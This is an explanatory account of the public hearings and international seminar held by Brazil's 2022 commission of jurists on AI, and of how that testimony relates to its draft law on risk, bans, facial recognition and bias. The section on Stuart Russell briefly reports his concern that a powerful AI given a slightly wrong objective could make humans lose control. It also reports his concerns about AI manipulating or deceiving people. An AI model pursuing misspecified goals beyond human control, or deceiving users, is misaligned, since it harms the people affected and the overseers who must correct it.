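# The 2022 public hearings and international seminar of Brazil's commission of jurists on artificial intelligence

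## Why did the commission consult the public, and whom did it hear?

In 2022 a commission of eighteen jurists drafted a law on artificial intelligence for Brazil's Senate. While drafting it, the commission held twelve public hearing panels with Brazilian speakers, ran a two-day seminar with experts from abroad and invited written submissions. On 6 December 2022 it delivered a draft of 45 articles in a final report of more than 900 pages, which also summarizes the consultation and includes extracts from the testimony. Most of the draft went into Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced in May 2023.

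Pacheco had also created the commission, known in Brazil as CJSUBIA, on 17 February 2022. Its chair, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, was a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional questions of federal law. Laura Schertel Mendes, a professor of civil law at the University of Brasília, was rapporteur, the member who compiles and presents the text. The other sixteen members came from universities, law practice and public service. They included Miriam Wimmer of the national data protection authority, Bruno Bioni of the research and training organisation Data Privacy Brasil, and Danilo Doneda, a leading scholar of data protection who died in the last days of the commission's work.

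The commission's mandate was to prepare a *substitutivo*, a single text to replace three AI bills then before the Senate, Bills 5.051/2019, 21/2020 and 872/2021 (Senado Federal, *Relatório Final*, 2022). At the first meeting, Mendes described harms that a law would have to address, such as wrong medical diagnoses, hiring systems that learn from biased records, and people losing their liberty because facial recognition misidentified them (Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022).

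### The bill that the Senate wanted to replace

Of the three bills, 21/2020 was the pressing one, because the Chamber of Deputies had already passed it in September 2021. According to Senator Eduardo Gomes's *Parecer* (2024), an opinion written for a later Senate committee, the bill's ten articles defined AI, listed aims and principles, set guidelines for public authorities, and left regulation to the agencies of each sector. The two Senate bills were even shorter.

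*Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (García and Venturini, 2024), a study of who took part in the commission's consultation, describes critics' objections to both the bill's text and the Chamber's handling of it. The Chamber had used its urgent procedure, an exceptional route that lets deputies skip formal requirements and waiting periods, and the committee in charge had held only three hearings. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of some fifty digital-rights groups, contrasted the few months spent on the bill with the four years of debate on the country's internet law. It also objected that the bill offered no concrete means of dealing with systems that put people at risk.

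Speakers at the commission's own hearings also made the second complaint. Paulo Rená, of the internet research institute IRIS, pointed out that the bill had no method of enforcement, such as an impact study. Raquel Lima Saraiva, of the Recife institute IP.rec, added that it contained no sanctions. In its final report, the commission names twelve speakers who wanted concrete provisions as well as principles, and four who wanted the law to stay general. One of the four, the civil law professor Caitlin Mulholland, thought that anything beyond principles would be premature. Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes, a lawyer and professor, was unsure that Brazil needed an AI bill at all. Mendes later overstated the agreement when she reported "a certain consensus" across all twelve panels on the need for concrete rules, since the record shows a clear majority.

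Brazil had precedents for a slower and more open process. The drafters of the Marco Civil da Internet, the internet law of 2014, held a two-stage online consultation on it in 2009 and 2010. According to García and Venturini, the first stage drew more than 800 comments, and in the second, participants had 45 days to comment on the draft article by article, read other people's comments and vote them up or down. Only 27% of Brazilian households had internet access in 2010, which limited how open the consultation was. The General Data Protection Law of 2018 also went through online consultation.

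Several members of the commission named these two laws as models on the day they took up their work. Doneda, one of them, warned that the concepts behind the earlier laws had been far more settled than anything in AI. In the explanatory memorandum that opens the final report, the commission gives the same precedent as its reason for consulting the public. But it did not copy the second stage of the internet law's consultation. Submissions closed on 10 June 2022, when the drafting had barely begun, and the commission's account of its work includes no later round of public comment on draft articles.

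### The dispute over who sat on the commission

The commission may also have consulted the public in response to criticism of its membership. On 23 February 2022, six days after Pacheco created the commission, the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede published an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The letter welcomed the commission but objected that Pacheco had appointed no Black or Indigenous jurists, even though AI systems threaten to deepen discrimination against these groups. It also criticized the commission's poor regional balance and its lack of computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists. The coalition asked Pacheco to appoint more members. It asked the commission to hold public hearings with gender and racial parity, and to set up thematic groups open to specialists from other fields.

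According to IRIS's *Artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2022), a blog post by a speaker from the third panel, the Senate's rules allow only people with legal training to sit on a commission of jurists. This explains the absence of computer scientists, but not the absence of Black and Indigenous jurists.

The same post presents the twelve hearings as the commission's response to the criticism, and García and Venturini repeat this, citing IRIS. Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) holds that the wider range of speakers at the hearings partly solved the problem. IRIS and Ação Educativa had both signed the letter, so they are judging the effect of their own criticism. The timing is consistent with the hearings being a response, since the commission adopted a work plan with public hearings five weeks after the letter.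 But the precedent of the two earlier laws would explain the hearings just as well, and it is the only reason the commission gives in its memorandum.

### From installation to delivery

The commission began work on 30 March 2022 with 120 days to finish. It planned three stages and devoted two of them largely to listening.

The hearings took place over four days. On 28 April, the panels discussed what to regulate, which regulatory model to use, and which principles to follow. On 29 April, they discussed the economic setting, the experience of particular sectors, and risk. On 12 May, they covered bias and discrimination, technical reliability, and rights such as explanation and human review. On 13 May, they covered civil liability, supervision, and tools for innovation. The speakers included academics from Manaus to Porto Alegre, a federal judge, a hospital's legal director, the bankers' federation,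 the national confederation of industry, Google, Meta, and a number of digital-rights groups. TV Senado streamed all the hearings on YouTube. García and Venturini found 3,454 views for the first day's recording and 1,226 for the last.

On 18 May the commission met for 23 minutes to take stock. Mendes summed up the four days and announced that the deadline for written submissions, originally 13 May, had moved to 10 June. The meeting is on record in Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The commission then divided the drafting among five groups of its own members:

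- concepts, foundations and principles, under Clara Iglesias Keller;
- rights and governance rules, under Wimmer;
- risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment, under Bioni;
- measures to encourage innovation, under Mariana Valente;
- supervision and enforcement, under Doneda.

These groups were thematic, as the coalition had wanted, but did not include the outside specialists it had asked for. None had civil liability in its title.

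The international seminar followed on 9 and 10 June, with seven panels and more than twenty speakers. On 14 July, Pacheco extended the deadline by another 120 days, to 7 December. From July to December, the commission worked mostly in closed internal meetings. It approved the report unanimously on 1 December and submitted it on 6 December.

### Who spoke and who wrote

The commission claims in its final report to have gathered plural views from the public sector, academia, industry and the non-profit sector, from different regions of Brazil and from speakers of "múltiplas identidades raciais e de gênero" (multiple racial and gender identities), but it gives no figures. IRIS put the share of Black speakers at 25%, which it called low but a substantial advance. Nobody has been able to check that figure against official data because the Senate published none on race or gender. García and Venturini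 declined to guess either from people's names.

They took the hearing and seminar participants from the Senate's online list of panels and speakers, and the written submissions from the list at the back of the final report. They sorted each entry into the categories that Senate staff had used for the written submissions, then separated companies from business associations. They determined location mainly from the institution's address. Someone who declared two affiliations could be counted twice, so the 61 hearing speakers became 63 entries.

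| Sector | Hearings | Seminar | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 26 (41%) | 11 (42%) | 13 (12%) |
| Private sector | 19 (30%) | 5 (19%) | 37 (35%) |
| Civil society | 13 (21%) | 6 (23%) | 19 (18%) |
| Government | 5 (8%) | 4 (15%) | 6 (6%) |
| Individuals | – | – | 30 (29%) |

The commission decided whom to invite to the hearings and the seminar, and it invited more academics than any other group. Anyone could send a written submission, and the private sector sent the most. Trade associations accounted for 40 of the 61 private-sector entries across the three channels, and 32 of those 40 were written submissions. Associations wrote on behalf of banks, financial technology firms, insurers, telecoms and software companies.

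García and Venturini found no submission from a trade union or other workers' organisation, except possibly an association of Black jurists, if it counts as a professional body. Of the 19 civil society submissions, four came from the digital-rights coalition and only four from groups whose concerns reach beyond technology. The academics were mostly lawyers, and more than three quarters of them specialised in innovation, technology and communications. García and Venturini argue that written submissions take staff, money and early notice, so an open invitation does little for those who lack all three. This is plausible, but the study did not measure anyone's resources.

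Participation was also uneven geographically. Of the 50 hearing entries listed by Brazilian city, 20 were in São Paulo, 10 in Brasília, 10 in Rio de Janeiro and 10 in the rest of the country. São Paulo's share of the written submissions was 38%. These numbers probably overstate the concentration somewhat, because an address shows where an institution has its office, and a national association in São Paulo may have members across the country.

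The two researchers, Jamila Venturini and Juan Manuel García, both work for the digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales, which sent a speaker to the seminar and made a written submission. Venturini also testified on the bias panel on 12 May and was one of the twelve speakers who called for more than principles. They therefore have a stake in the argument that civil society was too thinly represented. That stake matters more for their interpretation than for their counts, which rest on public lists.

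Their figures also differ slightly from the official ones. The commission reports 102 written submissions. García and Venturini give 103 in their text, as does Gomes, but 105 in their tables, which count double affiliations separately. The difference between 102 and 103 is unexplained but too small to affect the shares. The "individual" category creates more uncertainty. Most of its thirty submissions came from people with an institutional affiliation, so the true share of at least some other sectors must be higher than the table shows.

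### Telling influence from agreement

When Cueva presented the text for approval, he said it reflected the consensus, or at least the average, of the opinions the commission had gathered (Senado Federal, *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). That is difficult to verify because the members argued in private. On the day of delivery, Cueva and another member, Claudia Lima Marques, both said that members had spoken little in the public meetings and a great deal in the internal ones (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022).

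If an article of the draft matches a speaker's advice, that alone is weak evidence that the speaker influenced the article, because the commission had other sources of ideas. The members had views before they heard any speakers, as one of them, Ana Frazão, admitted at a meeting on 30 March, a month before the first hearing. At the same meeting, Cueva described the European Union's plan to regulate AI according to risk. The Senate's consultants also supplied a study of more than 600 pages on AI regulators in 31 countries.

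The commission's choices relate to the consultation in three ways. The commission credits some choices to the consultation, in its memorandum or in a recorded meeting. This is the best evidence that the consultation had influence, though the commission was proud of having listened and so had some reason to give it too much credit. Other choices agree with what people said, but nothing from the commission connects the two. Others go against the advice, as when the commission left out the ban on facial recognition that civil society groups had urged. In those cases the commission may have listened to the advice, but it was not persuaded.

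Article 42 of the draft, on copyright, belongs with the credited choices. It concerns text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large numbers of works, which developers also use to train AI systems. Under the article, research organisations, journalists, museums, archives and libraries may mine works without infringing copyright if they meet four conditions:

- the aim is not simply to reproduce, display or spread the original work;
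- the use goes no further than its purpose requires;
- it does not unjustifiably harm the economic interests of the rights holders;
- it does not compete with the normal exploitation of the works.

They must also store any copies securely and keep them only as long as the work requires. Others may mine works for analysis in AI systems on the same terms if they obtained the works legitimately and do not communicate them to the public.

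The commission's memorandum says that Article 42 aims at the balance various actors had requested in their communications to the commission. The commission also heard testimony to this effect. In her review of 18 May, Mendes quoted a professor whom the minutes call Alan dos Santos, apparently the copyright scholar Allan Rocha de Souza of the fourth panel. He had argued that countries which permit data mining tend to innovate more, that those who mine data in Brazil often work at the edge of legality, and that present-day research cannot do without it. Mendes added that the panel had wanted data mining permitted without reducing the remuneration of authors and artists. Article 42 contains both the permission to mine data and the protection for authors and artists.

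The commission credits the submissions only with the balance it struck on data mining, and it names none of the senders. The idea of addressing data mining was its own, or at least predated the submissions, since "databases, copyright and mining" was already an item in the work plan of 30 March. The consultation seems to have shaped how the commission answered a question it had put on the agenda itself.

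The draft had no sponsor for some months. In April 2023 Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2023) called for its formal introduction in the Senate, and Pacheco introduced it the following month as Bill 2338/2023. A temporary Senate committee heard 83 more speakers that autumn, and the bill later went to the Chamber of Deputies. A special committee there held twelve hearings between May and September 2025 and opened a further series of regional and international seminars that October, according to *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025), a report from Bioni's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil.

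## What did the foreign experts tell the commission?

The commission's international seminar of 9 and 10 June 2022 had 26 speakers. The first day's three panels covered democracy and fundamental rights; other countries' experience of regulating AI; and transparency, bias and due process. The second day's four panels covered data protection, risk-based regulation, the views of particular sectors, and liability, according to that day's official result sheet, Senado Federal's *8ª Reunião, Ordinária* (2022).

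Cueva opened the seminar by pointing out that Bill 21/2020 borrowed the idea of regulating by risk and context from the European Union's proposal, though without the bans, and took from the United States the idea of leaving supervision to many agencies. He hoped the guests would discuss international best practice, regulatory techniques and liability. Mendes said that Brazil could not ignore the international side of the subject, but that more than 20 hours of hearings had shown that the country's inequality and structural racism could make many of the risks worse.

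Most of the guests spoke through interpreters, and the Senado Federal's transcript of the first day records the interpreters' hurried Portuguese. The arguments are usually clear, but the exact wording is unreliable. García and Venturini found that the recording of the first day had 629 views and the recording of the second had 831, fewer than for any day of the hearings.

### Where the speakers came from

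By García and Venturini's count, 13 of the 26 speakers came from the United States, 11 from Europe, one from Latin America, one from Africa and none from Asia. Seven of the Europeans worked at universities and two at the European Commission. The Latin American speaker was María Paz Canales of Derechos Digitales, the researchers' organisation. The African speaker was Teki Akuetteh, a lawyer who had been the first head of Ghana's data protection commission.

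The count goes by institutions' addresses, so it doesn't show two speakers' connections to Africa. Jake Effoduh studies AI in sub-Saharan Africa and spoke explicitly as an African. The moderator introduced him as a doctoral researcher at Osgoode Hall Law School in Canada, but the count includes no Canadian. The World Privacy Forum's *International conference final agenda* lists him under the World Economic Forum, which has its headquarters in Geneva, so the two researchers probably did the same. The agenda lists another speaker, Nanjira Sambuli, under two American institutions, but her talk was about Kenya.

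Only three speakers drew on African experience. Estela Aranha, a member of the commission, remarked that the seminar had heard little from the Global South.

### The European proposal and its European critics

Irina Orssich, who led the European Commission's work on AI policy, presented the law it had proposed in April 2021, which she described as a pyramid. At the bottom were uses that the European Commission considered harmless, subject only to voluntary codes of conduct. Above them were systems such as chatbots, whose makers would have to tell people they were dealing with AI.

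The proposal focused on high-risk systems. Some were products that already had to meet safety rules, such as toys and medical devices. Others were on a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, credit and law enforcement. Suppliers would have to train and test these systems on sound data, document them, provide for human oversight and check that they met the rules before putting them on the market. The proposal would ban practices in its highest risk category, including manipulation and social scoring by public authorities. It did not cover systems built exclusively for military use.

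Brazil was looking at a model that might still change. Orssich hoped that negotiations would end in 2023 and admitted that even the definition of AI was very controversial. Hans Micklitz, of the European University Institute in Florence, said 4,000 amendments had been proposed.

The Europeans on her panel had some criticisms of the proposal. Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann, a law professor in Frankfurt, called it an important step but thought it left too much AI practically unregulated, since the lower levels of the pyramid carried little more than duties to inform. She also found the rules for high-risk systems too procedural and advised Brazil to set more substantive standards. She argued that rules that rely on companies to check themselves work only as well as they are enforced.

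Micklitz complained that the proposal left out the consumer. European law treats only some consumers as vulnerable, such as the very young and the old. He and his co-authors held that everyone is vulnerable online, because by his estimate only about 5% of people can judge what they are consenting to, while companies such as Google and Amazon have years of data on each of them. He proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that companies would have to show they were not manipulating their customers. He also thought Brazil had a better starting point than the EU, because its consumer law has a constitutional basis and reaches further into society than the EU's market-centred law.

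### Fundamental rights and the definition of AI

Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a former judge of Germany's constitutional court, argued for regulation because of the power of large technology companies. He said the court was moving towards holding such companies to the fundamental rights that bind the state. He did not trust them to regulate themselves, and wanted independent certification and an independent supervisory agency. Like the Brazilian civil society groups, he called unsuccessfully for a ban on biometric surveillance of citizens.

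Mireille Hildebrandt, who teaches law in Brussels, warned that high-level principles would not protect anyone and said that protection depends on the detail of binding law. Her example was the European article on human oversight, which requires the people in charge of a high-risk system to understand what it can and cannot do, allow for their own tendency to trust a machine, and be able to overrule it. Her argument supported the majority view at the Brazilian hearings.

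She wanted lawmakers to define AI by its effects and set aside the scientific dispute about the term. An Excel spreadsheet is not normally AI, but she argued that people still need protection when an insurer or a welfare office uses one for complex calculations that exclude them.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, reached a similar conclusion. He criticized a definition of AI, apparently the one in Bill 21/2020, because it covered only systems that learn. Many AI systems do not, including Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and nobody doubted that Deep Blue was AI. The definition also made the law depend on the technique a system used. Two systems might make identical decisions, one using AI methods and the other a simple table, and a law that covered only the AI version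 would give companies a reason to switch to the table.

The remaining fault was that the definition assumed people give a system its objectives. Russell said that AI researchers had long worked this way but had come to see it as a mistake, because in the real world nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. His main worry was that people would lose control of the future in precisely this way, by giving a powerful system a slightly wrong objective. His remedy, set out in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), is to design systems that remain uncertain about what people really want. Unfortunately, he added, such systems would fall outside the definition.

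Russell also raised dangers closer to hand:

- **Manipulation.** He wanted the law to treat social media and computer games that change people's behaviour as high-risk. Ordinary liability law would miss the harm, because a person whom an algorithm has turned into an extremist does not feel harmed and will not sue. He suggested something like a clinical trial. If people say beforehand that they do not want to become extremists, and the algorithm makes them so, that is evidence of harm.
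- **Deception.** People should know when they are talking to a machine. He imagined someone confiding for months in a friend in virtual reality who turns out to be a sales bot for expensive watches.
- **Killing.** The most fundamental right is the right to life, and no algorithm should be allowed to kill a human being.

Little of this appears in the draft, and nothing in the text shows Russell's influence rather than Europe's. The commission defined AI broadly enough to include systems based on logic, as Russell wanted. But its definition still refers to a given set of objectives and to particular techniques, the two features he had criticised, and it closely resembles wording that EU governments were negotiating in 2022. The draft gives people a right to know that they are interacting with AI, but so did the European proposal. It does not list social media algorithms as a high-risk use or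 ban autonomous weapons. Its rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems in use and do not address the design problem that Russell thought could cause humanity to lose control.

### Bias, business and data protection

Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought algorithms should be judged by their results. Lawmakers often hope to deal with biased systems by making them transparent, which he considered the easy part. Looking inside an algorithm may explain very little, and one that looks perfectly neutral can reproduce the discrimination in the data it learned from. If an algorithm systematically disadvantages a group, it can be redesigned or abandoned without proof that its makers intended this.

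Chander wanted outside researchers and regulators to be able to feed data into AI systems and examine the output. This complicates privacy law, because an auditor cannot check for racial bias without data on race. He compared the effort required of companies to affirmative action, which Brazil already had in its universities. He also objected to the bill encouraging public agencies to adopt AI, because he was not confident that the technology was ready.

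On the same panel, Bojana Bellamy urged lawmakers to regulate with restraint. She ran the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank, and had spent twelve years as global director of data privacy at the consultancy Accenture. She argued that Brazil's data protection law already covered many automated decisions and that a new law should not duplicate it. Lawmakers should concentrate on decisions with serious effects on people, set out the results they wanted and let companies work out how to achieve them. They should also consider what society loses when companies do not use AI. She recommended sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, and said that one in Britain had led to a better product and better official guidance.

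Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, openly disagreed with Bellamy. She thought his approach treated AI as inevitable and left lawmakers only able to react. In her view, those who wanted to use AI should have to justify it, and lawmakers did not have to prove that regulation was necessary. She also wanted people affected by AI to have a remedy, which she found missing from the European debate. The commission's draft contains a chapter of rights for affected people, while the European proposal had none.

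Industry had its own panel on the second day. According to BSA, an association of software companies, the speakers included its own Christian Troncoso, IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, and Pat Aufderheide of American University. Troncoso focused on points from BSA's recent submission to the commission. García and Venturini note that IBM was also among the companies that sent written submissions.

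The data protection panel took up Bellamy's point that much of the law already existed. In Senado Federal's transcript of the second day, Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, compares the EU's data protection law with Brazil's. European regulators read theirs as a general ban on important decisions made by machines alone, with exceptions. Brazil's law has no such ban, but it lets people request a review of the decision and ask for the criteria behind it. If a company refuses to explain because of its business interests, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

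Zanfir-Fortuna and her colleagues had examined more than 70 European cases, one of which shows a limit of data protection law. A company in Hungary used AI to detect emotions in recordings of customers' calls so that it could call the angriest customers back first. Hungary's data protection authority fined the company about 650,000 euros in early 2022, but the system's maker faced no consequences. This is a good argument for a separate AI law, which can place duties on developers as well as on the companies that use their products.

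### The warning against copying

On the first day, Effoduh came closest to an outright warning against copying foreign law. He said Brazil had its own priorities, strengths and weaknesses, and the interpreter continued, "Não existe como copiar essas especificações do Brasil" (there is no way to copy these specifications of Brazil). The wording is clumsy, but the meaning is fairly clear from the context. Effoduh had just asked the commission to consider how technology had affected people in Brazil's past, to prevent an "imperialismo algorítmico" (algorithmic imperialism). He wanted Brazil to scrutinize AI bought from abroad carefully and support local systems. He also doubted that risk categories would be easy to apply everywhere, and thought Brazil should name the sectors of most concern, such as predictive policing.

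Sambuli used Kenya to show what can go wrong when a country adopts a rule from elsewhere without the conditions that support it. Kenya was considering an automated system to decide who should receive a public benefit, apparently housing. The system would draw on data from social media, telephone and electricity companies, and credit bureaus. But digital lenders had already put many poor Kenyans on the bureaus' lists of defaulters, so the system might turn away the people who most needed help. Others lacked the identity documents or internet connection to apply. Kenya's data protection law gave people rights over automated decisions, but Sambuli could not say how a complaint would work in practice. On the second day, Akuetteh made the related point that a country should ask whether it mainly researches, develops or uses AI before writing its law.

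In its explanatory memorandum, the commission refers to the warning against copying, and the draft has Brazilian features, most clearly in its treatment of discrimination. The commission took its definitions of direct and indirect discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil promulgated in 2022. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a group at a disadvantage without a legitimate reason. Chander had also described this kind of harm, but the commission names the convention as its source.

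The draft also has provisions specifically for vulnerable groups. For example, systems intended for them must be transparent and use simple language. These provisions are less distinctively Brazilian, because the European proposal also banned systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities.

The draft's structure is largely European. It bans a few uses, lists others as high-risk, and divides the resulting duties between suppliers and operators, much as the European Commission had divided them between providers and users. Both texts ban subliminal manipulation and social scoring by the state. The commission borrowed the framework and adapted parts of it to Brazil, roughly as Mendes had proposed in her opening remarks, before any of the foreign guests had spoken.

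## How did the consultation bear on the draft's rules on risk and rights?

The commission wrote in its memorandum that it wanted to combine risk-based and rights-based regulation. Under risk-based regulation, the duties attached to a system grow with the harm it could do, while rights-based regulation gives people affected by a system certain rights however risky it is.

The Senado Federal's final report describes risk-based regulation as the dominant position at the hearings and quotes 13 speakers in favour, from Rony Vainzof of São Paulo's commerce federation to André Lucas Fernandes of the Recife institute IP.rec. These speakers disagreed about what should follow once a system counted as risky, and especially about when the law should intervene.

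Sergio Paulo Gallindo, who headed Brasscom, an association of information technology companies, said advanced countries legislate late to encourage innovation. He wanted "surgical" rules that dealt with problems as they appeared, and thought it unreasonable to fix levels of risk rigidly while the technology was still developing. Andriei Gutierrez of Câmara-e.net, a digital business association, also wanted the law to deal with problems after they arose.

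Jamila Venturini wanted developers to show before release that a system was safe, stable and tested, and wanted a moratorium on any system without such guarantees. Rodolfo Avelino of Insper, a university in São Paulo, said a system should be used only after passing an evaluation. Heloisa Estellita, a law professor, reached a similar view from criminal law. If a system's behaviour is unforeseeable, prosecutors may be unable to prove intent or negligence against anyone involved. She thought such a system should be kept off the market.

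Ivar Hartmann, also of Insper, thought lawmakers could combine risk and rights and had only to decide how much of each to use. He doubted that Brazil could rely on lawsuits alone and suggested that some sectors might need licences in advance. José Renato Laranjeira of LAPIN, a research group on internet policy, proposed a law that would cover every system, with stricter duties for those that could do more damage. The draft takes this approach, but the commission credits neither man with it.

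### Who decides what is risky?

Tainá Junquilho, a law professor, had noticed that Bill 21/2020 based the degree of intervention on risk but did not specify who would grade the risk. At the seminar's panel on risk, Eike Gräf of the European Commission said this was the legislator's job, because companies that assessed themselves could declare their own practices harmless. Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association, wanted interested parties to help set the criteria and warned against treating whole sectors as high-risk. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum wanted controls before release but had little confidence in bans, because moratoria are temporary.

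The written submissions were divided on the same question. All sectors supported risk-based regulation, but the business association Brasscom wanted companies to classify their own systems, with no list of high-risk activities in the law. Idec, a consumer group, wanted the authorities to draw up a list and to regulate an impartial assessment before release. Businesses did not entirely agree with each other, since the internet association Abranet asked for clear criteria to give companies legal certainty.

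The commission's answer begins with Article 13, which requires a supplier to make a preliminary assessment of a system's risk before the system goes on the market or into service. A supplier that decides its system is not high-risk must keep a record of the assessment. The competent authority, the federal body that would enforce the law, may reclassify the system and penalise a supplier whose assessment was false or incomplete.

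The draft's approach to risk classification is a compromise. Companies classify their own systems, as Brasscom wanted, but they must classify every system in advance, and a regulator can overrule them. Avelino's proposal went further and would have made release depend on official approval, which the draft does not require.

### Bans and high-risk uses

Article 14 bans systems that use subliminal techniques to induce people to behave in ways that endanger their health or safety, and systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups to induce such behavior. It also bans illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by the state, but not by private companies.

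Coalizão Direitos na Rede and LAPIN had both asked the commission to ban five uses. The draft treats them very differently:

| Use | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Social scoring | Banned for public authorities, with the qualification above |
| Facial recognition in public spaces | Allowed for continuous use in public security only under special conditions; otherwise high-risk |
| Predictive policing | High-risk |
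| Emotion recognition | People exposed to it must be told; not in itself a high-risk use |
| Autonomous weapons | Not mentioned |

Câmara-e.net, a business association, had argued that even for the greatest risks, the law should require safeguards and leave the technology available. On most of the five uses, the commission ended up closer to Câmara-e.net than to the digital-rights groups.

The commission put a list of high-risk uses in the draft law itself, which Idec favored and Brasscom opposed. Article 17 lists fourteen. Eleven are critical infrastructure, education, hiring and the management of workers, access to essential services, credit scoring, emergency dispatch, the courts, autonomous vehicles, health care, biometric identification and border control. The other three concern criminal and administrative investigations, including systems that estimate how likely someone is to commit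 a crime.

Suppliers and operators of these systems must document them, keep automatic logs, test their reliability and work to prevent bias. They must also let the people supervising a system override it or switch it off. Fernanda Viégas of Google had asked for part of this when she told the commission that developers document almost nothing about the limits of their models and data, and that regulation could help a great deal.

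A list of risky uses gives companies certainty but soon goes out of date. Two law professors at the seminar, Mafalda Miranda Barbosa and Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, therefore preferred general criteria. The commission used both a list and criteria. Under Article 18 of its draft, the authority can add a use to the list if it meets at least one of nine criteria, such as large scale, harm that is hard to reverse, or a similar system having caused damage before. The authority must first consult the public and any regulator responsible for the sector.

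The authority could add uses to both the excessive-risk and high-risk categories, apparently without a new vote in Congress. The article mentions only identifying new cases, so it is unclear whether the authority could also remove a use that proved safe. Gallindo, who wanted classifications to change with the technology, would presumably have wanted the authority to be able to do both.

### The impact assessment

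Articles 22 to 26 require an algorithmic impact assessment for every high-risk system. The assessors need technical, scientific and legal knowledge and must be functionally independent, though they may work for the supplier unless the authority requires outsiders. They prepare the study, identify and reduce the risks, and then monitor those that remain. They must record the system's benefits and dangers, how many people it might harm and how badly, and test results, especially from tests for discrimination.

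If the harm could be irreversible, the assessors must also consider incomplete or speculative evidence. LAPIN had asked the commission to include this precautionary principle. The assessment continues throughout the system's life, and each update requires some consultation of interested parties. Anyone can read the conclusions, except for trade secrets, in a public database.

Venturini asked for published reports on the risks found, the measures taken and the reasons for continuing to use a system. The draft provides for the first two but does not require a public justification for continued use. Article 21 is stricter for public bodies, which must stop using a high-risk system if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks identified.

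Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes, of Data Privacy Brasil's school, warned that risk assessment can become a checklist, with a company trying to satisfy the regulator and losing sight of people's rights. Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil wanted independent experts to review systems. The draft reduces the danger Gomes described by making the assessment's conclusions public and allowing the authority to demand an outside audit. It does not remove the danger, because a company ordinarily still pays for and organises the study of its own product.

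The commission probably did not get the idea of impact assessments from the consultation. In its memorandum, it says it included the section on them because they are prominent in American and European regulation. Several Brazilian speakers had also wanted them, but the commission does not mention those speakers in its explanation.

### Facial recognition in public places

Paulo Rená complained that Bill 21/2020 placed no limits on AI in public security. He told the commission about a movement to ban police use of facial recognition, which he said arose largely because the technology had proved inescapably racist. Silvio Almeida, of the Instituto Luiz Gama, said more generally that some technologies should be banned or put under a moratorium.

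Most of the civil society groups that wrote about facial recognition wanted some kind of ban. Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked for a total ban in public security. Idec wanted a ban to cover systems that infer a person's emotions, gender or age, and Privacy International wanted facial recognition kept out of schools. The Federal Police opposed a ban, arguing that a trained person would make the final decision and answer for any mistake. Microsoft favoured regulation that set limits on use.

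The training school of the Federal Public Defender's Office took a middle position. It proposed a ban or moratorium on remote biometrics, with specific exceptions that were set in advance, proportionate and strictly necessary.

Article 15 is closest to this last proposal. It concerns systems that continuously identify people at a distance in places open to the public. The police could use them only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge had given authorisation connected with an individual criminal case. Even then, the purpose would have to be one of three:

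- prosecuting crimes with a maximum prison sentence of more than two years;
- searching for victims of crime or missing people;
- dealing with a crime in progress.

The federal law would also have to require an official to review each match before anyone acted on it, which answers part of the Federal Police's argument.

The commission states in its memorandum that it made these systems depend on a specific law because many contributions had pointed to their dangers. This is unusually direct evidence of influence. The commission did not go as far as a permanent ban in response. The European proposal had also put some police biometrics in its highest risk category, but the contributions evidently strengthened the case for caution.

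The article would have worked as a moratorium, one of the two options Almeida had mentioned. The police could not have used continuous remote identification until Congress passed the specific law.

The article also leaves problems unsolved. A camera used to find one suspect has to scan everybody who walks past, so a judge's order in an individual case does little to protect the privacy of the others. The police probably could not obtain an order in time to deal with a crime in progress. The article covers only public security, so a shop or stadium that used facial recognition would have to meet the rules for high-risk systems but would not need a special law or a judge's permission.

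### Bias and discrimination

At the panel on bias, Almeida said that technology is never neutral because people make it. He wanted developers to avoid discrimination and also show what they were doing against it. Denise Carvalho, speaking for the researcher Fernanda Carrera, wanted developers to check for bias when they collect and prepare data and when they build and evaluate models. Tarcízio Silva, a fellow of the Mozilla Foundation, asked for an explicit commitment to anti-racism.

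Speakers disagreed about how much a law could achieve. The computer scientist Nina da Hora thought regulation could reduce algorithmic racism but not end it, because the underlying problem is social. Rená thought the law should still make eliminating algorithmic racism its principle.

Article 12 of the draft prohibits systems that may cause direct or indirect discrimination, but allows different treatment for demonstrated, reasonable and legitimate reasons. Developers of high-risk systems must take measures against structural social bias in their data and assemble an inclusive team. These duties come close to what Almeida and Carvalho had asked for. Silva got less, since the word "racism" does not appear in the articles, although the commission calls racism central among Brazil's structural inequalities in its memorandum.

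Article 21 may work against the other provisions. It forbids public bodies from processing data on race, colour or ethnicity in biometric systems unless a law expressly allows it, presumably to prevent racial profiling. But without such data, a police force might not be able to tell that its system misidentified Black people more often than white people.

### Explanation and human review

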